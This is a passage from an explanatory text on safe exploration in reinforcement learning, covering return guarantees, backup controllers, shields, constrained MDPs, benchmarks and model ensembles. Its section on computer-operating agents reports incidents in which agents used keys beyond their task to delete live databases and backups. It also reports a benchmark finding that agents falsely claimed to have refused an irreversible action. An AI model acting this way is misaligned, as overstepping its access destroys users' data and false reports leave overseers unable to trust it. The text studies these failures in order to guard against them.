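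The jar has to be strong enough to hold any gas the test produces. A drop weighs about 50 mg. If all of it turned into a gas as light as ammonia, the gas would take up about 70 ml at room temperature, so the pressure in a 100 ml jar would rise by about 0.7 atmospheres. A whole millilitre would add about 14 atmospheres and might burst the jar. The robot can make this estimate without knowing what the liquid is, because a drop cannot give off more than its own weight in gas. Designers would still want a wide safety margin, since the detergent might also give off gas and a violent reaction would heat the gas.

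### A sufficient chance of getting back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, let an agent explore only while it has at least a set probability of returning. Unlike SafeMDP, their method allows for doubt about where an action will lead. The agent has a home state s₀, and at some random time T someone recalls it. Its exploration policy πₒ is "δ-safe" if there is a return policy πᵣ for which

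E_β[ E[ B | explore with πₒ until T, then return with πᵣ ] ] ≥ δ.

Here B is 1 if the agent eventually gets home and 0 if it doesn't, β represents the agent's current beliefs about how the world works, and the user chooses δ. The formula averages over those beliefs, so δ is a probability of return under them, and they may be wrong.

The same return policy has to work in every possible world. Suppose a storeroom door will lock behind the robot, leaving two other exits. One leads back to the corridor and the other to a staircase the robot would fall down, but it can't tell which is which. Although there is certainly a way back, the robot has only a 50% chance of taking it.

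Planning with an average of the possible worlds can also mislead. Suppose the only way back is a door that either always opens or never does, and the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that it opens. In the average model, each push has an independent 80% chance of working, so the robot seems certain to get home if it keeps pushing, even though its real chance is 80%.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. No known method solves every problem of this kind in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They therefore used an approximation that errs on the side of safety. The agent plans with the average model but subtracts a penalty wherever it is unsure what an action will do. For a move that either always works or never does, the penalty is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that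 it works. For the door this is 0.32, and the estimated chance of return, v, satisfies

v = 0.8 − 0.32 + 0.2v,

which gives 0.6. The estimate is too low, but it can never be too high if the beliefs are right. The agent uses it as follows:

1. For every state, it finds the return policy with the highest estimated chance of getting home.
2. Among the exploration policies whose estimated chance of return is at least δ, it picks the one that promises the most reward and new information.
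3. It takes one step, updates its beliefs and plans again.

The agent treats its current position as home each time it plans, so δ applies to each plan and not to the whole journey. The agent doesn't have to be able to reverse each move immediately. In the earlier workshop version of *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel required only that it could do so eventually. A robot could therefore go down a step too high to climb if it knew another way back.

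They tested the method in a simulation of a rover exploring 2 km by 1 km of real Martian terrain. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. It had a rough height map from orbital data and measured nearby heights more precisely as it travelled. The table shows how much the rover reduced the uncertainty in its map, measured as entropy, over 15,000 steps.

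| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

With no requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned less than half as much as it did under the most cautious setting that still let it explore. A 98% requirement calculated from the plain average model worked as badly as no requirement. At 100%, the rover could not explore at all. The 70% setting produced by far the best map, but the operators of a mission with one expensive rover might not accept up to a 30% chance of losing it.

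### Getting home after doing harm

The formula measures only whether the agent gets back. If the robot has bleach in its tank and mops up an acidic drain cleaner, the mixture fills the room with toxic chlorine gas. The gas doesn't affect the robot, which drives back to its charger, so B is 1 and its policy counts as perfectly safe.

The designers could redefine home as "at the charger, with clean air in the room". The robot would then need some way to clear the air, such as a fan. But the fan wouldn't undo the harm to a cleaner who had already breathed the gas. The robot would have had to check that the room was empty and close the door before it started to protect that person. Turchetta and colleagues concluded from their Mars simulation that an exploring agent needs both a way back and a separate check on safety.

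Sometimes returning makes the harm worse. A robot that has explored a radioactive site may come back contaminated and endanger its operators. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Exploring hazardous environments with mobile robots* describes a trial designed around this danger. Spot, a four-legged robot, had to map a large underground structure with narrow corridors and poor light while avoiding radiation and keeping a safe route back to its starting point. The researchers simulated the radiation to protect their team.

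Stephens et al (2024) explain the approach in *Planning under uncertainty for safe robot exploration using Gaussian process prediction*. A Gaussian process predicts the hazard in places the robot hasn't visited. These predictions go into an MDP, along with the robot's uncertainty about its own movements. The robot then chooses where to go next by weighing the information it expects to gain against the predicted danger and the distance. The trial showed that a real walking robot could plan this way while building its map. It could not show how well the predictions match real radiation, but RAIN Hub, a British research programme on robots for nuclear sites, reports that a related method did well on gamma-ray readings collected by a wheeled robot.

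### Backup controllers

Amodei and colleagues suggest that an aircraft may safely dive towards the ground if a trusted policy can pull it out in time. A backup controller applies this idea at every step. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, gives the example of a robot that is learning to run fast without falling over. Its backup policy slows it to a stop and then keeps it standing. The algorithm works like this:

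1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. A simulator predicts the state that this action would lead to.
3. From that state, the simulator runs the backup policy for up to N steps.
4. If the simulated robot comes to a safe rest without passing through an unsafe state, the real robot carries out the proposed action.
5. If it doesn't, the real robot takes the backup policy's action instead. It goes back to step 1 at the next moment, so it need not come to a complete stop before the learned policy can resume.

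Bastani proved that a robot starting in a safe resting state will always stay safe under this rule. It still has a route to safety after every step because it either takes an action that passed the check or continues along a route it has already checked.

In a simulated test, a cart had to move to the right while keeping a pole within about 9° of upright. The learned policy was trained on 200-step runs and was safe on runs of that length, but in 1,000-step runs the pole was within the limit in almost none of the states. With the backup controller, the pole stayed within the limit throughout, though the cart travelled less far in the original test.

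The proof assumes an exact simulator, accurate sensors and a backup policy with known safe resting states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) replaces the exact simulator with a model learned from experience. The backup policy takes over unless the model's estimated probability of recovery is high enough. Designers can divide the permitted risk among the steps, so a 1% risk over 1,000 steps allows 0.001% at each. They must still supply a backup policy, a region in which it always works, and limits on outside disturbances.

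*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) describes a method that doesn't need a simulator. The agent copies a safe but mediocre policy, remembers the states it has met, and then tries small random variations. If it gets further than a set distance from every remembered state, the original policy takes over. This suits a helicopter, whose speed and position show when it has entered an unfamiliar state. It suits the office robot less well, because an acid might look so much like a remembered puddle of water that the safe policy never takes over.

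Stopping is a good backup for many moving machines, because a stopped car can't hit the wall. But a chemical reaction can continue after the robot lifts its mop and backs away. If the robot's model includes that possibility and the robot can't neutralise the liquid, no stroke of the mop will pass the check.

### Shields

A shield also checks each action, but a program works out in advance which actions to allow. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a learning agent that controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent tries to save energy, but it must never let the tank overflow or run dry. After opening or closing the valve, it must wait at least three seconds before changing it again.

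The designers know that an open valve lets in one to two litres a second and that at most one litre a second flows out. The program treats the task as a game against the tank. It finds all the situations from which the agent can stay safe however the tank behaves, and the shield allows only actions that keep the agent within them. For example, the agent may not open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at two litres a second could raise the level from 93 litres to 99. The designers can build the shield without specifying how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the agent is there to learn.

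A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. A shield that replaces actions has to stay on after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid the unsafe ones itself. Both versions need a model that covers everything the environment might do. If the valve let in four litres a second and the model assumed less, the shield would allow the agent to open it at 93 litres and the tank would overflow.

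A hard-coded override triggers a fixed response to a specific warning sign, such as making a helicopter climb when it is too near the ground. For the spill, designers could program the robot to back away from any liquid with a pH below 3. That rule wouldn't cover bleach, which is alkaline, or petrol, for which a pH reading means little. A shield works out consequences from its model, so it can detect dangers that nobody listed, such as opening the valve at 94 litres, but not a chemical reaction that the model leaves out.

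The usual shield forbids any action that might lead to harm, however unlikely, which in an office could rule out nearly everything. Designers may prefer to accept a small overall risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can then both guarantee that the risk stays within the chosen limit and allow every policy that meets it.

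For example, suppose the limit is a 50% chance of an accident. A faulty lift takes the robot to the first or second floor with equal probability, and each floor has a switch that always causes an accident. A policy of pressing the switch only on the first floor carries a 50% risk, which is within the limit, but a policy of pressing it on either floor always causes an accident. When the robot is about to press the first-floor switch, the shield has no information about what it would have done on the second floor. The shield must either block the press, which may be part of an acceptable policy, or allow it and risk permitting an unacceptable one.

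Heck and colleagues also point out that the probabilistic shields in common use, which block an action only if it raises the risk by more than a set factor, don't guarantee a limit on overall risk, because the risks they allow can add up. Their own shields guarantee a limit by using what has happened so far in the run, but they may need large logs of past decisions before they stop blocking too many actions.

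### Agents that operate computers

Language models now run commands, edit files and manage databases, and their mistakes can be permanent too. A user can always return such an agent to its starting state by restarting it, but that doesn't bring back deleted data, so users have to rely on other protections.

| Protection | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Shows what a command would change without changing it | The real command behaves differently, or has no such mode |
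| Staging copy | Confines the effects to a copy of the system | The agent is connected to the live system by mistake |
| Backup | Lets someone restore lost data | It is out of date, or the agent can delete it |
| Limited permissions | Prevent the agent from carrying out certain actions | The agent finds a password or key with wider powers |

An incident in April 2026 shows several of these failures. A coding agent in the program Cursor, running on Claude Opus, was doing a routine task for a startup called PocketOS. According to Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, the agent found an access key in the company's code, used it to reach the live database, and deleted both the database and its backups. The key gave the agent more access than the task required. With a backup that the key could not delete, the company could have restored its data.

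In July, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's live database after mistaking it for the test version. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that the agent had unrestricted permissions and that backups saved only part of the data. If the agent had used an account that worked only on the test copy, the same mistake would have produced only an error message.

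Limiting an agent to commands that name one folder may not protect files stored elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. An agent that deletes a folder containing a junction may also delete files in the linked folder. Running the agent on a separate machine therefore contains it better.

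Some software tests can be reversed in a way that chemical tests seldom can. In many databases, an agent can delete records inside a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect only when someone confirms it. If the agent expected to delete 3,000 old records and the count is 1.2 million, it can cancel the transaction and lose nothing. But cancelling doesn't unsend any email that the deletion triggered, and in PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, the command that deletes a whole database does not work inside a transaction.

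Other tools prepare a way to undo an action before the agent takes it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives each action a graded reversibility score and plans a sequence of recovery steps, which someone can inspect before approving the action. The paper contrasts this with SagaLLM, which generates compensating actions when it builds a workflow and runs them in reverse order if something fails, and with STRATUS, which saves checkpoints and uses a separate agent to undo changes.

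A check that needs fewer resources is to examine the command itself before it runs. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that does this for shell commands. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones. If 1% of an agent's commands were invalid, the program would raise about ten false alarms for each invalid command it caught. It would also miss the most dangerous mistakes, because a command that deletes the wrong database can be valid.

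Experiments suggest that current agents can't be trusted to make these checks themselves. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents know when not to act, found cases where an agent carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. The benchmark therefore checks the record of what the agent did as well as its final message.

*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether agents notice that reading something can remove an option. In 60 small game worlds, an agent could read records and then travel back in time once to change an event, but whatever it had read stayed true. For example, if it read that a train left at noon, it could no longer go back and delay the train. In a quarter to three quarters of episodes, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and the much older GPT-4o-mini read the record that trapped them. DeepSeek Flash rarely did.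 The two Claude models and GPT-6 Luna played perfectly when reading had no such effect, so they understood the rest of the game.

A one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented between a third and a half of these models' mistakes, and repeating it on every record prevented most of them. Neither helped GPT-4o-mini. The time travel is artificial, but some real systems delete a message as soon as a program reads it. Zhang's result suggests putting the warning on each action instead of relying on a general instruction to be careful. The reversibility classes in *Can You Undo It?* (2026) could supply such warnings, but a fixed label would not be enough, because a deletion can be undone only if a usable backup exists at that moment.

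## Limits on accidents during training

Containing a test makes an accident less harmful, but the robot may still have accidents while it learns. Designers can decide how many they will accept and build that number into the training. To do this, they give the agent a constraint cost, a signal separate from reward that counts harm. The robot could receive a cost of 1 whenever it injures someone or damages the floor, and 0 otherwise. An MDP with such a signal and a limit on it is a constrained MDP, or CMDP. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

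maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r is the expected total reward in an episode, J_c is the expected total cost, and d is the limit.

OpenAI explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine before training. If trips pay well enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly and paying the fines. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer fixes an acceptable collision rate instead, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate. Ray and colleagues prefer this because nobody can tell before training what collision rate a given fine will produce. If the fine is too small, the agent learns to behave dangerously, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

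### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to adjust the fine is the Lagrangian method, which combines the reward and the limit in one formula:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d).

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the penalty for each unit of cost. For each policy, λ takes the value that makes L lowest, and the algorithm looks for the policy whose L is then highest. If a policy breaks the limit, J_c − d is positive, so raising λ lowers L without bound. If a policy meets the limit, L is lowest when λ is 0, which leaves only the reward. The algorithm is therefore looking for the policy with the most reward among those that meet the limit.

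In practice, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and moving λ in the direction that lowers L. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_c − d), so the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_c − d)),

where η sets the size of the step. The fine goes up only when J_c is above d, which means that the agent must break the limit before the penalty rises.

Suppose the robot meets one unidentified puddle per episode, and one puddle in ten is reactive. Mopping earns 10 points but causes an accident if the puddle is reactive, while cordoning off the area earns 0. The limit is 0.01 accidents per episode. With a fine of λ per accident, mopping earns 10 − 0.1λ on average, so cordoning off is better only when λ exceeds 100. λ starts at 0, η is 10, and the algorithm updates λ after every 100 episodes. For simplicity, assume that the robot switches immediately to the best action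 under the current fine and that accidents occur at exactly their expected rate.

- While the robot mops every puddle, it has 0.1 accidents per episode, and λ rises by 10 × (0.1 − 0.01) = 0.9 per update.
- After 112 updates λ passes 100. By then the robot has mopped 11,200 puddles and had 1,120 accidents, ten times as many as the limit allows.
- The robot stops mopping, and λ falls by 0.1 per update. When it drops below 100, the robot mops for another 100 episodes and λ jumps back up.

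From then on, the robot mops in one batch of episodes out of ten. Its long-run average is exactly 0.01 accidents per episode, but in every tenth batch it averages 0.1. A real agent changes its policy more gradually, though its accident rate can still repeatedly rise above the limit and fall back below it.

The designers could prevent the early accidents by starting λ above 100. But they would need to know in advance how large a fine would stop the robot from mopping, which is what they are using the method to find out.

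### How many accidents a limit allows

A robot that meets a limit of 0.01 accidents per episode throughout training could still have an expected 100 accidents in 10,000 episodes. To reduce the expected number to one, the designers would need a limit of 0.0001, which is hard to check. To be 95% confident that a single policy meets that limit, they would have to run it for about 30,000 episodes without an accident, three times as many as in the training itself.

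Many papers also discount the cost, as they do the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an accident at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start, although the injury is just as bad.

A limit on the average also does not account for how the harm is distributed. Suppose one robot scuffs the floor in one episode out of ten, doing 1 point of harm each time. Another does no harm except in one episode out of 1,000, when it mops up a rare chemical and does 100 points of harm. Both robots average 0.1 points of harm per episode. Ray and colleagues describe constrained MDPs with other kinds of limit, some of which distinguish between the two robots.

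| Limit on | Example | Robot that scuffs floors | Robot that mops up the chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average | Expected harm of at most 0.1 per episode | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| Probability | At most a 1 in 10,000 chance of 50 points of harm in an episode | Within the limit | Over the limit |
| Every step | Expected harm of at most 1 point from the action taken in any state | Within the limit | Over the limit |

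The limit on every step, which seems the strictest, depends on the robot recognising which state it is in. If the rare chemical looks like every other puddle, and the robot meets one puddle per episode, the expected harm from mopping a puddle is only 0.1. The robot would then appear to be within the limit until it met the chemical.

### AI Safety Gridworlds and Safety Gym

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) included an early test of safe exploration, the island navigation task, in its set of small grid environments. A robot that isn't waterproof has to walk across an island to a goal. Stepping into the water breaks it and ends the episode. At every step the agent receives its distance from the nearest water, and it should keep that distance above zero even while it is learning. The researchers trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each.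 Both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. They ignored the distance signal because they had no way of using it.

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released two years later, moved the problem to simulated robots with realistic physics. The three robots were the simple Point, the wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo. Each had to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target while avoiding some combination of danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changed in every episode, so the agent could not memorise a safe route. In the 18 environments with hazards, the limit was 25 steps with unsafe contact in an episode of 1,000 steps.

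Ray and colleagues counted every unsafe step from the start of training and divided by the total number of steps to get a cost rate. They averaged the results over the 18 environments and scaled them so that PPO, a standard algorithm with no safety limit, scored 1 on each measure.

| Method | Reward at the end | Cost above the limit at the end | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
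| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods ended up close to the limit, but over all of training they still had about a quarter as many unsafe steps as PPO. They also gave up most of the reward. CPO calculates a new penalty at every update and had done better than Lagrangian methods in earlier work, but here it broke the limit in nearly every environment. Doggo learned to walk well without a limit, but when the Lagrangian methods trained it under one, it earned almost no reward.

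In Safety Gym, Doggo trained for 100 million steps, so even if it had kept exactly to the limit in every episode, it would have had 2.5 million unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues explained that standard methods that keep no record of old experience must "continually experience unsafe events" to learn about them. Such a method learns from each batch of experience and then discards it, so if the agent hasn't hit a wall recently, nothing in the latest batch shows that walls are harmful. Ray and colleagues suggested giving agents a memory, or a learned model of how the world responds to their actions.

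The cost rate can mislead because it is an average. Over a long run, later safe steps can hide a dangerous start, and an agent that alternates between recklessness and excessive caution can score the same as a steady one. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) proposes also measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. This would distinguish a robot that stands in acid for 100 steps from one that touches the edge on 100 separate occasions.

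### Benchmarks in current use

Safety Gym's successor, Safety-Gymnasium, came out in 2023. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, call it the most widely used benchmark for safe reinforcement learning in continuous control, which covers tasks like steering a robot's joints or wheels. Their benchmark, CRAX, runs similar tasks on a graphics processor at 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's top speed. It has eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. In one, a humanoid has to walk under a low ceiling, and in another, a spider has to walk with some of its legs off the ground.

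Each method trained for 500 million steps and counted as safe on a task if its final policy's cost was below 25 per episode. The table gives results for five of the methods over all 24 combinations of task and difficulty.

| Method | How it handles cost | Highest reward among safe methods | Safe at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 of 24 | 12% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 1 of 24 | 50% |
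| PPO with Lagrangian | Adjusts the fine as described above | 2 of 24 | 96% |
| P3O | Raises a penalty step by step while the agent is over the limit | 8 of 24 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Restricts how far each update can move the policy | 6 of 24 | 83% |

No method was best throughout. The Lagrangian method was the safest but seldom earned much reward, while P3O and FOCOPS earned more but broke the limit more often. These rankings can also change easily. On one task, changing a single general training setting raised the reward of three methods from about 30 to about 81, putting them ahead of FOCOPS. When agents had to learn from camera images instead of direct readings of their surroundings, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks. The office robot would also have to rely on images for much of its information about a puddle.

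The last column covers only the finished policy. A company training on real robots would also want to know how often each method broke the limit during training. *CSPO* (2026) therefore reports how long each method takes to become safe and how many violations it has.

Researchers also use the same benchmark with different limits. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to zero when it compares its method with ten earlier ones on Safety-Gymnasium. The Lagrangian penalty then rises only when the agent has an accident and never falls, because the cost can't go below zero. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the cost at each step, whereas Safety-Gymnasium is designed for a limit on the total cost of an episode. The paper has to convert the total into a threshold per step, so its results depend partly on how well that conversion works.

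### Starting from a policy known to be safe

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes algorithms that may break a limit slightly from those that must meet it strictly. Some of the strict algorithms come with a proof that, with high probability, they never break the limit, even while learning. These all need a policy already known to be safe with some slack, meaning its expected cost is strictly below the limit. The algorithm uses this slack to try something less certain, measures the cost, and goes further as its estimates improve.

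Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, published such an algorithm for agents with several goals, such as cleaning quickly and saving energy. At the start of each episode, it chooses at random between the known safe policy and a promising new one. Let γ be the safe policy's expected cost, τ the limit, and u the highest cost that the new policy could plausibly have given the evidence so far. If u is above τ, the algorithm picks the safe policy with probability

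ψ = (u − τ) / (u − γ).

Suppose the limit is 0.01 accidents per episode and the robot's safe policy, cordoning off puddles, causes 0.002. The robot has a new way of mopping that might cause as many as 0.05. Then ψ is 0.04/0.048, or 5/6, so the robot tries the new method in one episode out of six. The expected number of accidents per episode is at most 1/6 × 0.05 + 5/6 × 0.002 = 0.01, exactly the limit. As the robot collects data, u falls and the robot can use the new method more often. Once u reaches 0.01, it can use the new method in every episode.

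Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm runs has zero violation, and that the final policy's shortfall from the best safe one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T episodes. "Zero violation" means that the expected cost never exceeds the limit, so the robot could still have 100 accidents in 10,000 episodes. The expectation also averages over the random choice between policies, so in an episode where the robot tries the new method, its expected cost could be 0.05, five times the limit. The paper's "stepwise" version limits the cost at a particular step, but that limit is also on an expected value.

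The proof assumes that the numbers of states and actions are finite, that every episode has the same length, and that the agent observes the costs of its actions. The agent must also know the safe policy and that policy's expected cost. Part of the bound grows with 1/(τ − γ)², where τ − γ is the slack. If the slack is halved, that part becomes four times as large, and the agent needs 16 times as many episodes to bring it back down.

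Li and colleagues also relax the assumption about prior knowledge. If the agent knows a safe policy but not its cost, it can repeat that policy until it has measured the slack, still with zero violation. This may take a very long time when accidents are rare. For the robot's slack of 0.008, with one limit at a single step, 95% confidence and a planned run of three million episodes, their stopping rule would keep it cordoning off puddles for over a million episodes. If the agent doesn't know a safe policy, it has to search for one and may break the limit during the search. The total violation then has an upper bound that doesn't keep growing with the length of the run. This guarantee is useful for minor harm such as scuffed floors, but it is not acceptable for injuries as serious as blinding a cleaner, because it still allows some to happen.

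These methods cannot work with a limit of zero. Expected cost is never negative, so even the safest policy leaves no margin below the limit, and the robot can never try anything that might cause harm.

### Learning from human feedback within a limit

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the same approach to language models, which developers often train on people's judgements of their answers. The goal is to make the model as helpful as possible while keeping its average harmlessness score above a threshold. Every version of the model that runs during training must meet this requirement, including versions created only to test a small change.

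The algorithm keeps away from the threshold with a logarithmic barrier. It maximises

helpfulness + η × log(margin),

where the margin is the distance between the harmlessness score and the threshold, and η here sets the strength of the barrier. The barrier's push away from the threshold is η divided by the margin. If η is 0.1, the push is 0.1 at a margin of 1 and 10 at a margin of 0.01. Each round of training then has three steps:

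1. The model answers a set of prompts, and people judge whether each answer is acceptable. The algorithm estimates the margin from these judgements and subtracts the possible error. If the estimate is 0.05 and the error could be 0.03, it works with 0.02.
2. The algorithm makes small random changes to the model and generates new answers. People compare these with the originals, which shows which changes improve helpfulness and harmlessness.
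3. The algorithm updates the model, but keeps the change small enough that the margin can't lose more than half its value.

The guarantee requires the model to start above every threshold with some slack, and its behaviour to change smoothly with its parameters. The algorithm must know the formula that relates people's judgements to the underlying scores and be able to generate paired answers from the same random seed. Whenever the model is close to one or more thresholds, there must also be a change that would move it away from all of them at once. This condition could fail if, for example, making answers less toxic always made them more deceptive.

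Chen and colleagues compared their algorithm with a Lagrangian algorithm, which adjusts penalties. On an artificial problem with six states and three thresholds, the Lagrangian algorithm was below a threshold in 66.6% of training rounds, or 68.9% when the feedback was noisier, while the new algorithm was never below one. They then trained a three-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The Lagrangian algorithm raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.94 but was below the threshold in 43.5% of rounds. The new algorithm reached 2.74 and stayed above the threshold throughout.

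This is good evidence that an algorithm can keep to a limit throughout training and still improve, but the experiment was small. It adjusted only eight parameters and used other AI models in place of the people. According to the theory, developers would need at least 128 times as many human judgements to halve the permitted shortfall in helpfulness. As with the robot's accidents, the threshold applies to an average, so a model above it can still give some users a harmful answer.

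Both algorithms need someone to supply a safe starting policy. Li and colleagues suggest a cautious hand-written controller for a car, and Chen and colleagues suggest a model that has already learned from good examples. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, train the starting policy in a laboratory or simulator where accidents don't matter. This "guide" receives cost signals but no information about its future task, and learns to explore widely within the cost limit. In the real task, the guide collects the first data, and a "student" imitates it until the student can work safely alone. Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in the laboratory will be safe in the real task if the real limit is no stricter and the laboratory reproduces everything that affects the costs. The second condition would fail if the office robot encountered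 an unfamiliar chemical.

### Who decides what counts as harm

All these methods assume that the cost signal is right. If the designers count scorched tiles and spilled acid but forget fumes, the robot can stay within its limit while it poisons the air. Critics therefore object that specifying what people want is still a problem, and that constraints only move it from the reward to the cost, because the designers must already know what counts as harm.

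Ray and colleagues reply that an agent can learn the cost from people's judgements, just as it can learn a reward, so designers don't have to write the cost by hand. They also conjecture that keeping prohibitions separate from goals makes them easier to learn and reuse. A rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is little help in learning to assemble another.

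The reply is strongest for harm that people can recognise when they see it. The designers can assign a cost of 1 to every injury without knowing any chemistry, and the same signal covers acid, bleach and chemicals they have never heard of. But the robot receives that signal only after the injury. To warn the robot earlier, the designers would have to attach a cost to something that precedes the injury, such as touching a reactive liquid, which requires knowing which liquids are reactive.

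## Using an uncertain model of the world cautiously

To prevent the first injury, the robot has to predict harm before it acts. It therefore needs a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The robot can train this model, usually a neural network, on records of past actions and their results, as the ReQueST agent does. It can then carry out only the plans that look safe in the model.

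Relying on a single model is risky. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a policy searching for the highest predicted reward can find and exploit the model's errors. If the model misjudges only one mopping technique in a thousand but rates that one as the fastest, the planner will choose it.

A common remedy is to train several models, known as an ensemble, on the same records. Each network starts from different random settings and sees the data in a different order. Where there is plenty of data, the networks all have to fit it, so they tend to agree. Elsewhere they are free to differ. For M models f₁ to f_M, the textbook defines the average prediction μ and the disagreement u as

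μ(s, a) = (1/M) × Σ fₘ(s, a),

u(s, a) = (1/M) × Σ ‖fₘ(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖².

Suppose three models predict that a drop test will heat the liquid by 5, 8 and 30 degrees, and the safety limit is 20. The average is about 14 degrees, so a robot that plans with the average runs the test. A robot that requires every prediction to be within the limit does not, because one model predicts 30. The standard deviation, which measures how much the models disagree, is about 11 degrees. If the models had predicted 13, 14 and 16 degrees, the average would be the same, but the standard deviation would be only about 1 degree and both robots would run the test.

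Disagreement among the models is meant to measure gaps in the robot's knowledge, not randomness in the outcomes. If all the models predict that one mop stroke in ten will splash, they agree completely, even though any given stroke might splash.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about harm

R-max, described earlier, is dangerous because it assumes the best about every untried action. An agent can instead assume the best about reward and the worst about harm, because overestimating reward is usually easier to recover from than underestimating harm. If the robot overrates a new detergent, it wastes an afternoon but gets the data to correct its model, whereas if it underrates the heat from a reaction, it may never be able to repair the damage.

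The robot therefore rules out any action that breaks the limit in at least one plausible model. Among the remaining actions, it favours those that might earn a high reward and those for which the models' predictions differ, since it can learn the most from the latter.

For the drop test, this could mean using less liquid. If all three models treat heating as proportional to the amount, a test with a third of a drop should heat the liquid by about 1.7, 2.7 or 10 degrees. Even the highest figure is within the limit, and the result will show which models are wrong. If the thermometer shows a rise of 2 degrees, the retrained models might predict 5, 6 and 8 degrees for the full drop, and the robot can then test the full drop.

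Some researchers worry more about agents that explore too little. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a separate exploration policy that takes a high estimate of reward and a low estimate of cost. With the three models, the low estimate might be 5 degrees, so the robot would run the full test straight away. This may speed up learning in a simulator, but a robot testing an unknown chemical should use a high estimate of cost.

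### Starting from a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm called SOOPER that combines the two attitudes. It needs a limit d on the expected cost of an episode, an initial model with a known limit on its error, and a "prior policy" that is safe but not very good. The prior policy can come from a simulator or recorded data. For the office robot, the prior policy might be to cordon off every unfamiliar puddle.

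1. SOOPER trains its models on the data so far. It then estimates the total future cost of taking each action once and following the prior policy from then on. At every step it adds a penalty proportional to the models' uncertainty. This replaces a search for the worst plausible model, which would take too much computation.
2. It trains a new policy inside the learned model, with a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain. An imagined run ends at the point where the safety check in step 3 would fail. The new policy is then credited with a low estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there, so it learns to avoid failing the check whenever it can safely do better.
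3. In the real world, the new policy proposes an action. SOOPER adds the cost already incurred in the episode to the estimate from step 1. If the total is below d, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the prior policy acts.
4. At the end of the episode, SOOPER adds the new data to its records and returns to step 1.

Suppose the cost limit is 10, the robot has incurred a cost of 4, and the model predicts 3 more. An uncertainty penalty of 2 brings the total to 9, so the robot takes the action. If the penalty were 4, the total would be 11 and the robot would follow the prior policy instead. The penalty shrinks as the robot collects data, so an action that failed the check may later pass. Bastani's backup controller also switches to a safe policy in time, but it needs an exact simulator.

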